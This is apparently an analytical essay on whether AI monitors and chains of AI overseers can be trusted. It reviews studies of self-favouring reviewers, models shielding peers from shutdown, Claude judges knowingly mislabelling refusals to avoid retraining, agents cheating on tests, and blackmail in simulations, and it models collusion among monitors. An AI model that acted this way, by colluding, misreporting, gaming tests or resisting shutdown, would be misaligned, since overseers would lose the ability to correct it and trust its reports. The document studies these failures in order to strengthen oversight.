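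Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by having models rate the same action when it appeared in different places in a conversation. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some its own. In the baseline version, the user submitted code or a proposed action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In another version, the same action appeared in the model's own previous turn. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on fixes to real software, insecure code, risky actions on a computer, and a simulated office where an assistant could leak confidential documents.

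Models often gave an action a better rating when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure change. Khullar and colleagues checked the ratings of software fixes against tests that showed which fixes worked. When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own fix from the previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, so the model was lenient mainly toward the fixes that could do harm if approved.

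In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias was strongest when the model had written the code and the code appeared in the model's own turn. The effect was often much weaker when someone else's code appeared there, although it persisted in the computer-use scenarios.

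This can mislead a company that tests its reviewer on stored faulty changes, because other people or models wrote them. In the software-fix setting, formats that scored 99% on such a test scored only 89% and 92% on the model's own work. The payment company avoids the problem as long as its reviewer works in a separate conversation. The problem would return if the company saved money by asking the agent to approve its own changes at the end of each session.

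The models in this experiment could see the faults, since they found them in a new conversation, but nothing suggests that they meant to protect themselves. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend a course of action because they started it, and conclude that something resembling collusion can arise in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. They tested models from 2025 or earlier in short, simple interactions, so the size of the effect in a long working session is unknown.

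### Regard for other models

A reviewer in a separate conversation might still favour the agent because it is another AI system or belongs to the same model family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies welfare regard, the disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another model for its own sake. Monitoring, correction and shutdown are standard tools of oversight, but some writers on AI welfare count them as possible harms to the system. An overseer that agreed might have a motive to shield the agent. The paper cites *Peer Preservation* (2026), which found that all eight frontier models it tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, including by inflating its evaluation.

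Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings, such as managing a subagent that receives insulting comments and sharing a computer with another agent that can't get its work done. Claude Opus 4.8 acted with apparent regard for the other model 38% of the time on average, and the others 27% to 32% of the time. Claude and Gemini acted this way more often toward models from their own families than toward other models, while Grok did so less often toward its own.

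One experiment separated the effect of the other model's name from the effect of its behaviour. Opus 4.8 was buying supplies from a list when another agent asked it for $1,987, which would force Opus to give up an item it was supposed to buy. The other agent was either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and was labelled as one of the two, not always correctly. Opus gave the money in 88 of 160 sessions when the agent was labelled Opus 4.8, and in 33 of 160 when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The agent's true identity made almost no difference. Opus gave the money in 37% of sessions when the agent was really Opus 4.8 and 39% when it was really GPT-5.5.

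Opus rarely mentioned identity in its explanations. When Cassel and colleagues repeated the Opus–Opus version with summaries of its reasoning, the other agent's identity came up in 20 of 40 sessions. In one session, Opus reasoned that copies of itself were not really in competition.

The name mattered a great deal in the purchasing experiment, but stating who wrote the code hardly mattered in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Giving away money is a favour, whereas a reviewer's work is closer to rating code, which is a judgment, so the purchasing result is only indirect evidence about oversight.

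Cassel and colleagues also put models in the role of a monitor. Each read a conversation in which one agent insulted another, and could either intervene or let it continue. Intervening meant leaving about 30 other conversations unreviewed. Opus intervened 85% of the time when the insulted agent shared its name and 63% of the time when the agent had one of four other names. But in a separate run with twice as many decisions per name, the gap was only 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.5 to 11.9). The experiment also tested whether monitors would protect an agent from abuse, rather than whether they would excuse an agent's fault. Cassel and colleagues say nobody has established a connection between welfare regard and collusion in current models.

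Cassel and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident that agents joined the attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers".

### Labels that a judge knows to be wrong

The clearest evidence of an AI overseer seeing something and misreporting it comes from one of Lynch and colleagues' case studies. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the business deploying it. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI models, and in the other eight, with a system to surveil citizens or classify them politically. A judge model had to label each transcript according to whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

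The prompt told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. An honest label would therefore help train the refusals away. In another version, Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about how the labels would be used. The table gives the number of wrong labels in 90 calls to each Claude judge.

| Judge | Honest label trains refusals away | Use of label not stated |
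|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 35 |

Models from other developers made far fewer errors when the honest label would train refusals away. Kimi K2.6 gave 13 wrong labels in 90 calls, DeepSeek V4 gave 11, GPT-5.5 gave 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1.

Some of the Claude judges' errors had nothing to do with the consequence. Even when the prompt didn't state one, they sometimes misread the question and argued that a refusal complied with a higher-level instruction or a safety rule. But on the same transcripts, Opus 4.8 gave 50 more wrong labels when the prompt stated the consequence. Lynch and colleagues also reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would train refusals away. Opus 4.8 then gave only 3 wrong labels, and Mythos Preview gave 15. A judge that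 simply couldn't recognise a refusal would have made about as many errors in every version.

Under a stricter definition of "non-compliant" that explicitly included ethical refusals, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 77 to 6. But it returned no valid label in 68 of its 90 calls, mostly because it refused to choose one. Under the same definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 83 calls. Lynch and colleagues consider declining to label acceptable, since the person relying on the judge can see that it has declined.

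They then restored the looser definition and added an official option to decline. Most Claude judges usually took it, but some still gave the wrong label, ranging from 4 of 90 times for Mythos Preview to 24 of 90 for Sonnet 4.6. These cases are the most troubling because the judge had an honest way to avoid helping with training it objected to.

The same thing happened when a model had carried out a whole audit before labelling the result. When the honest label would train refusals away, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all 10 of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, the models mislabelled none of 30 audits.

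Lynch and colleagues caution that these rates don't predict how often a judge would mislabel ordinary work, because the scenarios were simulated and the researchers had searched for ones that produced interesting failures. The comparison between developers is also weak, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend and didn't look equally hard for subjects that might influence GPT or Gemini. Reasonable people could disagree about the correct label for a few of the transcripts. The comparison within each model is much stronger, because only the stated consequence changed.

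It is also unclear whether the judges were siding with another Claude model or with what it had done. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the training as a change to future versions of itself, while elsewhere it objected only to discouraging an AI from refusing harmful requests. If the judges were siding with the agent's conduct, a judge from any developer could also side with an agent when it agreed with what the agent did.

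### Models that report misconduct

An AI model can also report another system's misconduct. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave agents coding tasks with one test that contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. Each team had three agents running the same model and a scripted fourth, all sharing a chat. In 140 of the 420 teams, the scripted agent announced that it had cheated to pass its own test. The researchers counted how many of the 420 real agents in those 140 teams mentioned this in their final reports to the user without being asked.

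About 30% of the agents reported the cheating, but rates differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in 56 of 60 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 52 of 60, while the other five models together produced only 18 reports from 300 agents. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its lack of reports wasn't a decision to protect the cheat. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no clear difference, with reporting rates of 31% with the warning and 29% without it.

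The two Claude models also never cheated, while the other five cheated in most of their attempts. An agent that has taken the same shortcut may have less reason to regard it as misconduct. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after reading the scripted confession, compared with 3.4% in teams where the fourth agent said nothing. An overseer that reads an agent's excuse may adopt the excuse along with the facts.

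These agents worked alongside the agent that cheated but weren't appointed to oversee it, and a reviewer told to look for cheating might report it more often. Still, the results are evidence that AI systems don't generally cover for one another. Older Claude models misreported refusals they approved of, while newer ones reported cheating, which they presumably didn't approve of. Both findings are consistent with an AI overseer's verdict depending partly on whether it approves of the conduct.

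Models can also report their own misconduct when someone asks them about it separately. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) put twelve models under pressure to meet a performance target they could reach by breaking a rule. For example, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could meet its quota by falsifying their laboratory results. A panel of four models scored each agent's actions. Li and colleagues then asked each model to judge its own record.

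Eleven of the twelve models had committed violations, and they called 247 of their 298 violations (83%) unethical. Grok 4.20 did so for 46 of its 49, and GPT-5.5 for 14 of its 17. The lowest rate was 61%, for a small open model from OpenAI. Li and colleagues left each judge's assessment of its own work out of the panel's scores to guard against favouritism. Including these assessments would have changed the classification of only 6 of the 318 runs concerned.

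This is good evidence that a model can judge itself fairly when asked separately. It fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a new conversation restores most of a model's judgment. But these models still committed the violations they later recognised, and an overseer must object before the action takes effect.

### Comparing the remedies

The payment company could buy its reviewer from another developer. This should prevent the bias toward a model's own output and any bias toward its own model family. It might also have reduced the number of wrong labels in Lynch and colleagues' experiment, although they chose the transcripts with Claude's values in mind. But if the company replaced a Claude reviewer only because its agent was also a Claude, it might end up with one of the models that seldom reported cheating, so it would need to test how the new reviewer handles misconduct.

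Hiding the agent's name is easy, and the purchasing experiment suggests it would remove one source of favouritism. It wouldn't be enough if the reviewer recognised the style of the code, or if the code still appeared in the reviewer's own turn of the conversation. It also wouldn't help if the reviewer approved of the change itself, because the prompt refund code looks equally fair to customers whoever wrote it.

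The company could instead not tell the reviewer what will happen to the agent after a block. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the consequence removed most of the wrong labels, but a capable reviewer may guess what was left out. The reviewer also needs to know some consequences, such as whether a faulty change could empty a bank account. The company can reasonably tell the reviewer about the risk to customers and leave out any plans to retrain the agent.

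Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post about an informal test with 150 cases, provides some support for separating the reviewer from the agent's arguments. An AI auditor had to decide whether another model's decisions met a company's policy. The audited model always had some evidence, but not enough. When the audited model couldn't reply to the auditor's first verdict, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 cases. When it could reply, the auditor switched from objecting to approving in about 12% of cases, without any new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

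The test was small, and the post doesn't name the models. If the true failure rate without a reply were 11%, roughly the overall rate before the reminder, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases. The auditors may also have been persuaded by the agent rather than sympathetic to it, and the test can't distinguish the two. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer should record its verdict before hearing from the agent.

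The post proposes that once the auditor has objected that the evidence doesn't meet a requirement, it may approve only if the audited model supplies the missing evidence or the auditor openly drops the requirement and explains why. At the payment company, a reviewer that had objected to a new reference number on each retry couldn't approve the code just because the agent called the risk small. The agent would have to correct the line or show that the bank refuses duplicate payments. Strange Loop Canon admits that this rule is strict, because a better analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

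Whichever model the company uses, it seems worth defining the reviewer's task precisely and letting the reviewer decline. If it declines, the change can stay out of the live system until an engineer reads it. The company then learns that the reviewer objects to the refund policy, which a false approval would have hidden. The company should also keep the rule that allows one payout per approved request, because that rule works the same way whatever the reviewer's view of the agent or the policy.

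### What would settle the matter

None of these experiments tests the whole sequence that matters for control, where an agent does something its operator has forbidden and the assigned reviewer sees it and could stop it, but lets it through. A direct test would start with faulty changes that the reviewer reliably catches in a new conversation when the agent is unnamed and faces no stated consequence. Researchers would then vary the agent's name, the penalty it faces and whether its motive is sympathetic. They would also need cases where the agent acts only for its own advantage, because an overseer that protects ethical refusals might still report theft. If approvals rose when only the name or the penalty changed, the reviewer would be siding with the agent.

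The researchers would also have to fix the scenarios before seeing results and use reviewers from several developers. Lynch and colleagues call for shared test settings that don't favour any one developer. The study would need about 430 reviews per condition, compared with 90 calls in the labelling experiment, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 5% to 10%. Measuring welfare regard in the same reviewers would show whether those with more of it let more faults pass.

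A reassuring result would be harder to interpret than a worrying one, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation. The model's rate of blackmail in a simulated office rose from 0% to about 7%. The payment company could make its tests harder to recognise by placing them among the reviewer's ordinary work, with the same format and apparent consequences as real changes.

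## Who oversees the last overseer

The payment company can test its reviewer with planted faults, but something has to run the tests and read the results. If a second model does that, the company may want a check on that model too. Juvenal's question of who guards the guards is especially pressing in a fully automated hierarchy, where no human reviews individual actions or can stop them.

The worry amounts to an argument with six steps:

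1. An overseer provides real control only if it is under control itself.
2. An overseer is under control only if some overseer controls it.
3. So every chain of overseers goes on forever, returns to an earlier member, or ends with an overseer that nothing controls.
4. A chain can't go on forever, because the supply of overseers runs out.
5. A circle creates no control, because each member depends on control that the others don't yet have.
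6. A chain that ends with an uncontrolled overseer provides no control either. By the first premise, the last overseer doesn't control the one below it, which therefore doesn't control the next, and so on down to the agent.

It follows that nobody controls anything, which is false, so at least one premise must be wrong. The first is the most doubtful. Nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so it applies equally to a chain with a person at the top and gives no reason to prefer such a chain.

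### Controlled, or only reliable?

Under Dennett's definition, A controls B if A can bring B into the states that A wants, whether or not anything controls A. The economist Leonid Hurwicz makes a similar point in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), which mentions a device in car parks that slashes the tyres of anyone who drives out through the wrong exit. The device enforces the rule without a guard, and nobody has to guard the device as long as it works.

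But unlike a row of spikes, a reviewer model changes from year to year. Suppose each month there is a 2% chance that an update breaks the reviewer, so that it approves everything from then on. If nobody checks, the chance that it still works after three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. If an engineer tests it at the end of each month and repairs it when necessary, it is broken only about 2% of the time.

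People who watch others can also get worse at it. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models a monitor whose ability to detect manipulation needs regular investment. While she detects nothing, belief in her ability falls, which discourages her from investing. She lets the ability decay, although she could have prevented manipulation forever.

So the first premise should be weaker. An overseer has to be reliable, and if its reliability can change, someone or something has to be able to notice and correct it. This still requires further levels of oversight, since the engineer's tests might go wrong as well, but the requirements at each level are weaker than at the one below. If she notices a broken reviewer only half the time, it is broken about 4% of the time instead of 2%, which is still far better than with no check at all.

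An overseer might behave well even with nothing overseeing it, so the second premise, that an overseer needs another overseer to be under control, may not hold. Hurwicz calls people "intervenors" if their ethics rule out corruption and they have the power to discourage it in those below them. He thought such people were rare but did exist. A reviewer model would need to be trained to have the same disposition, and the judges that mislabelled refusals are a reason not to assume that the training would work.

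### Why a longer chain doesn't help

Without any intervenors, a chain of monitors has problems long before it runs out of monitors. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain in which each monitor can investigate the previous one and accuse it of making a false accusation. A monitor that finds real wrongdoing can also take a bribe to keep quiet.

Measures against bribes and measures against invented accusations then work against each other. In Tirole's model, the reward for exposing a false accusation must at least match the guilty monitor's fine to prevent a bribe. The expected fine for inventing an accusation must in turn be at least as large as the reward. As a simplified example, suppose the next monitor catches an invented accusation 80% of the time. If the first reward is 100, the fine must be at least 125, because 80% of 125 is 100. The second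 monitor's reward must then be at least 125 and its fine at least 156. By the twentieth monitor, the reward is nearly 7,000.

Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in such a chain investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours can strike a deal. The chain could end at a monitor that reported truthfully whatever the reward, and Strulovici concludes that institutions depend heavily on ethical behaviour. It might also end at a simple program that can't take a bribe, if the program can perform the task. At the payment company, the rule allowing one payout per approved request is a reasonable place for a chain to end.

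### A human who reads summaries

Chains of oversight in public life often end with voters. Hurwicz describes corrupt police whose supervisors are elected. If voters throw out the supervisors, the next ones have a reason to make the police do their job. The voters are at both the top and the bottom of the chain, because the police guard them. Voters are useful overseers because they hear about burglaries from their neighbours as well as from official statistics.

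Suppose the payment company puts an engineer at the top of an automated hierarchy, and she sees only a daily summary written by a model. The reviewer fails badly on one day in a hundred. If the summary mentions 80% of these failures and never raises a false alarm, a clean summary lowers the chance of a failure that day from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the model writing the summary misreads the same code as the reviewer, it might mention only 10% of the failures. She then learns almost nothing from a clean summary, because it lowers the chance only to about 0.9%.

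The last overseer can still switch the system off, be held to account, and hear customers' appeals. But she can't act on a failure she never hears about, and she may be blamed for failures in a hierarchy she couldn't see into. More detailed summaries won't help much if they come from the same source. She needs some evidence that doesn't pass through the hierarchy, such as the bank's own records, complaints sent straight to her, and a few original changes. She should pick those changes at random herself, because a model that chooses the sample controls what she sees.

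### Three reviewers in a ring

Hurwicz also suggested closing the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says this works if being watched makes a guard truthful, but that assumes most of what the circle was supposed to achieve. Strulovici objects that the circle is open to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect power over its own watcher.

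A simple model shows when that matters. Reviewer A checks B, B checks C, and C checks A. In every round, each has made a mistake it would rather hide, and each can report the mistake it finds or stay silent. A reviewer that reports a mistake gains r, and the reviewer that made it loses p. In a single round, it isn't stable for all three to stay silent, because each gains r by reporting, whatever the others do.

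If the three expect to keep working together, they can sustain silence with a threat. They all stay silent until someone reports, and after that everyone reports in every round. Let δ be the weight a reviewer gives to the next round compared with this one. Permanent silence is worth 0. If A breaks it, A gains r now but only r − p in each later round, so A prefers silence if

r + δ(r − p) / (1 − δ) ≤ 0,

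which simplifies to

r ≤ δp.

With a reward of 100, a penalty of 300 and δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 270, so silence is stable. B can't report A in return, because B doesn't check A. Retaliation goes around the ring instead, and C reports A.

The company has several ways to break the silence:

- It can raise the reward above 270.
- It can change the members so often that they have little reason to care about later rounds. Here δ would have to fall below one third.
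- It can promise immunity to the first reviewer that reports, as the US Justice Department does for the first firm in a cartel to come forward.
- It can include one reviewer that always reports. If A always reports B, B has nothing left to protect and gains by reporting C. C is then in the same position and reports A.

The fourth remedy is the most attractive, and it shows that a circle can work even if some members are untrustworthy. It also shows why three copies of one model make a poor circle. If one copy reports, the others probably will too, and if one prefers to cover for the agent, the others may do the same without being threatened.

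In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study an agent that can threaten to retaliate against a monitor. If the employer intervenes only when the monitor complains, any intervention reveals the complaint, so the threat keeps the monitor quiet. They conclude that the employer must make interventions a less reliable sign of a complaint. The payment company could investigate some reviewers at random, so that an investigation doesn't prove that anyone reported them. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) find that secretly randomising a monitor's incentives can also help, because a corrupt agent doesn't know how large a bribe the monitor would accept. Whether randomising is the best policy depends on what the agent and monitor already know about each other.

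Each of these remedies needs somebody outside the ring to pay the rewards, impose the penalties and act on the reports. James Madison's plan for American government in Federalist No. 51 (1788) also relies on outsiders. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government. He gave each branch the means to resist the others, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", but he described such measures as auxiliary precautions. He also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay. AI reviewers in a closed ring would check one another, but they would lack the primary control because they would not depend on anyone outside the ring.

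### Agreement among faulty overseers

A larger group could outvote a few bad members, and computer scientists know how large it has to be. In the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982, several computers must agree although some of them are faulty and may tell different members different things. If up to f members can be faulty, agreement requires a total of

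n ≥ 3f + 1

members. Four overseers can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two.

Three overseers can't be sure of agreeing on a verdict if even one of them may lie. Suppose that one overseer reads a change and sends its verdict to two others, A and B. A receives "block", but B says that it received "approve". Either the first overseer sent different verdicts or B is lying, and A can't tell which. With a fourth overseer, C, the three recipients can tell each other what they received and follow the majority. If only B is lying, A and C each see two votes for the true verdict. If the first overseer sent different verdicts, all three recipients see the same three messages and reach the same answer. Four overseers are needed only when messages lack unforgeable signatures. With such signatures, fewer are enough.

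The method gets the members to agree, but they can agree on something false. It also works only if no more than f of them are faulty, whatever the cause. Suppose each overseer fails independently on 5% of changes, and a shared misunderstanding about retries makes them all fail on another 1%.

| Overseers | Faulty members tolerated | Too many faulty, no shared fault | Too many faulty, with shared fault |
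|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Adding three overseers removes most of the independent failures but none of the shared ones, so the failure rate still can't fall below the common-cause floor. When the shared fault occurs, all seven overseers follow the procedure correctly and still approve paying the customer twice.

The same difficulty affects a more ambitious 2026 proposal for a society of AI agents that keep order among themselves. Thousands of agents would trade and negotiate while monitoring one another. If enough of them flagged the same agent, the network would slow it down, isolate it or shut it off. Supporters compare this to an immune system, which is imperfect but far better than nothing. No single monitor would have to be smarter than the agents it watched, and the network could respond much faster than people.

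Speed is an advantage, and so is the chance that other monitors will notice when one goes wrong. But a thousand monitors are much harder to deceive than one only if the same trick doesn't work on all of them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers, so a large population can spread misconduct as well as suppress it.

Some supporters want the standards for misconduct to develop from the agents' own interactions, because they doubt that people can keep imposing theirs. Such a society might be very orderly, but at the payment company, the agents might settle on a refund policy that suited them and isolate any agent that followed the company's. The network, rather than the company, would then have control in Dennett's sense.

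### Testing the monitor with planted violations

An outsider can check a monitor without repeating all its work by asking it questions whose answers the outsider already knows. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working paper; journal version 2012) starts with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, who compares the cash in the till with the night's bills. Bob can invent a mismatch if Ann pays him extra for finding one, but he can skip counting the money if she pays him the same whatever he says.

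In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Unless Bob counts the money, he doesn't know whether to report a mismatch. Airport security uses the same idea when it adds pictures of bombs to an inspector's X-ray screen.

In Rahman's general version, an owner usually tells a worker, Friday, to work but occasionally secretly tells him to shirk. A monitor, Robinson, reports what Friday did. If μ is the probability that Friday is told to work, the owner pays Robinson 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. When μ is 0.99, Robinson earns about 1.01 for correctly reporting work and 100 for correctly reporting shirking, or 2 on average if he always looks. If he never looks and always reports work, he earns 1 on average and saves effort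 worth 1, so he does equally well. Raising both payments by a tenth makes looking the better option, at 2.2 against 2.1.

Rarer tests need larger payments. If one case in 10,000 contains a planted violation, the payment for noticing it is 10,000, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have limits. The scheme also pays nothing for reporting a violation that the owner didn't request, because in the model Friday always follows his instructions. The coding agent, however, makes real mistakes, so the payment company would have to examine unexpected blocks and credit the reviewer for the correct ones.

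Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Suppose a monitor can cut corners in a way that no test could detect, because its reports follow the same pattern as proper monitoring whatever the worker does. It must then catch violations as often as proper monitoring would, so the owner has no reason to prevent the shortcut and nobody needs to watch for it. This is the best formal reason to ask for a reliable overseer instead of a controlled one. But the argument holds only if the reports follow that pattern in ordinary work as well as in tests. A reviewer that recognises tests and is careful only with those could pass every one and still miss violations elsewhere.

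Rahman shows that neither Robinson nor Friday can be the one who plants the violations. Robinson must not know the secret instructions, and Friday, to avoid paying Robinson, could disobey his own instruction. Even if a separate owner plants the violations, Robinson and Friday could both avoid effort if Friday told Robinson what the instruction was. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker might collude.

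At the payment company, a third party could insert the faults after the agent had finished, so the agent would have no secret to pass on to the reviewer. The third party would have to stop the faulty changes from going live, whatever the reviewer decided. It could give the company a list of the faults before the review, and a person or a short program could then compare the list with the reviewer's verdicts. That comparison is easy, but it is harder to judge whether the inserted faults resemble the ones that matter, especially if the third party and the reviewer are the same model.

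### Control as a property of the whole arrangement

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, argues that accidents can result from the way parts interact even when every part works as its designers intended. She therefore rejects the regress argument's view of control as something that one overseer hands down to the next. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply her reasoning to AI and place control in the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions.

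On this view, the payment company needs an arrangement in which refunds stay correct and something can repair any part that fails, rather than a final overseer. The payout rule limits what a bad reviewer can do, the bank's records expose a bad rule, and the engineer can replace the reviewer or the rule. Even if this arrangement is another circle, the bank's records bring in facts that no member of the circle produced. The fifth premise, that a circle creates no control, is therefore false of circles that get independent information from outside.

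This view also makes it harder to claim control. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If the company switches off the coding agent, refunds already in the queue will still go out, and a second copy of the agent may continue to release changes. They list six things that affect whether people can intervene: whether they can observe what is happening, locate its source, use real authority, isolate the parts involved, manage without the system, and fall back on something independent. For example, a company may have the legal right to switch off its refund system but not dare to, because nobody remembers how to pay refunds by hand. They offer the list as a way to organise an assessment and give no formula for combining the six.

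### When AI systems build their own monitors

An oversight arrangement can look varied and still depend on one source. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent three months reviewing the argument, with little involvement from the company, for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

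One of their concerns is circularity, because DeepMind relies on AI models to create and test its safeguards against AI. If one of those models were misaligned, its routine work could leave the safeguards slightly weaker, and a more capable successor could take advantage of this months later. They add that checking the evaluation tools leads to an infinite regress. They rate this route to harm as low to moderate in plausibility but rising, and they don't claim to have found a case.

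The other concern can arise even with an aligned model. Teams first give AI low-risk work, find that it does well, and gradually check less. Eventually the model writes most of the software or runs much of the research, and people no longer understand the result well enough to see when it has gone wrong. Barrett and colleagues call this a functional loss of control and consider it highly plausible without strong oversight.

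An honest mistake by the coding agent at the payment company can hide the reviewer's failures. Suppose that the agent also wrote the program that scores the reviewer on planted faults. Of 100 faults, 30 involve retries, and the reviewer misses 25 of those and 2 of the other 70. Its true miss rate is 27%. But the agent misunderstands retries, so its scoring program discards those cases as invalid. The reported miss rate is 2 out of 70, or about 3%. Adding more faults won't correct this figure, because the error is in the scoring.

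A mistake in automated AI safety research could spread further than a mistake in a single monitor, because a flawed method for training monitors affects every overseer trained with it. If models invent the method, run the experiments and grade the results, the same misunderstanding could survive all three steps. People could still let models propose methods and build tools, while keeping some means of checking that the models had no part in, such as a set of hand-written faults and an old scoring program that someone still understands. If the old program reported 27% and the new one 3%, people would have a reason to investigate.

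### What would show that people can still correct it

People may still be able to correct a fully automated hierarchy from outside, even though machines make the individual decisions. They would need ways to discover that it had gone wrong, change its instructions, replace any part of it and stop the whole process. The payment company could test each of these directly.

The company could ask outsiders to plant faults at every level of the hierarchy, including the highest overseer and the program that scores the others. The outsiders would need tools that the hierarchy didn't build, and they would have to receive the results directly. The company could also adopt a policy that probably conflicts with the models' preferences, such as a lawful delay to some refunds, and see whether the payments change or only the reports about them. It could replace the highest overseer without warning and check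 that the levels below accept the new one. It could also shut down the whole system for a day, confirm from the bank's records that no automated payments went out, and have staff pay the urgent refunds by hand.

A few successful drills wouldn't prove much. If the hierarchy resisted correction one time in twenty, there would still be about a 5% chance that 60 drills in a row would succeed. An update to a shared model could also make earlier drills irrelevant, so the company would need to repeat them after major changes.

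Another weakness of drills is that a system may recognise one and cooperate only until it ends. Barrett and colleagues argue from experience in other safety-critical industries that testing an opaque system's behaviour can't by itself justify a high-stakes deployment. They want evidence about the whole deployed system and the organisation around it. They modelled the kind of system in which Gemini might operate as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the language model.

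For this reason, the most convincing evidence would be about the parts of the arrangement that work whether or not the models cooperate. Staff should be able to cut off the hierarchy's access to the bank with a switch that none of its models can reach, and the manual process should be able to handle the workload. If the company has both, it can recover even from a hierarchy that passed its drills dishonestly, provided that someone outside the hierarchy notices in time.
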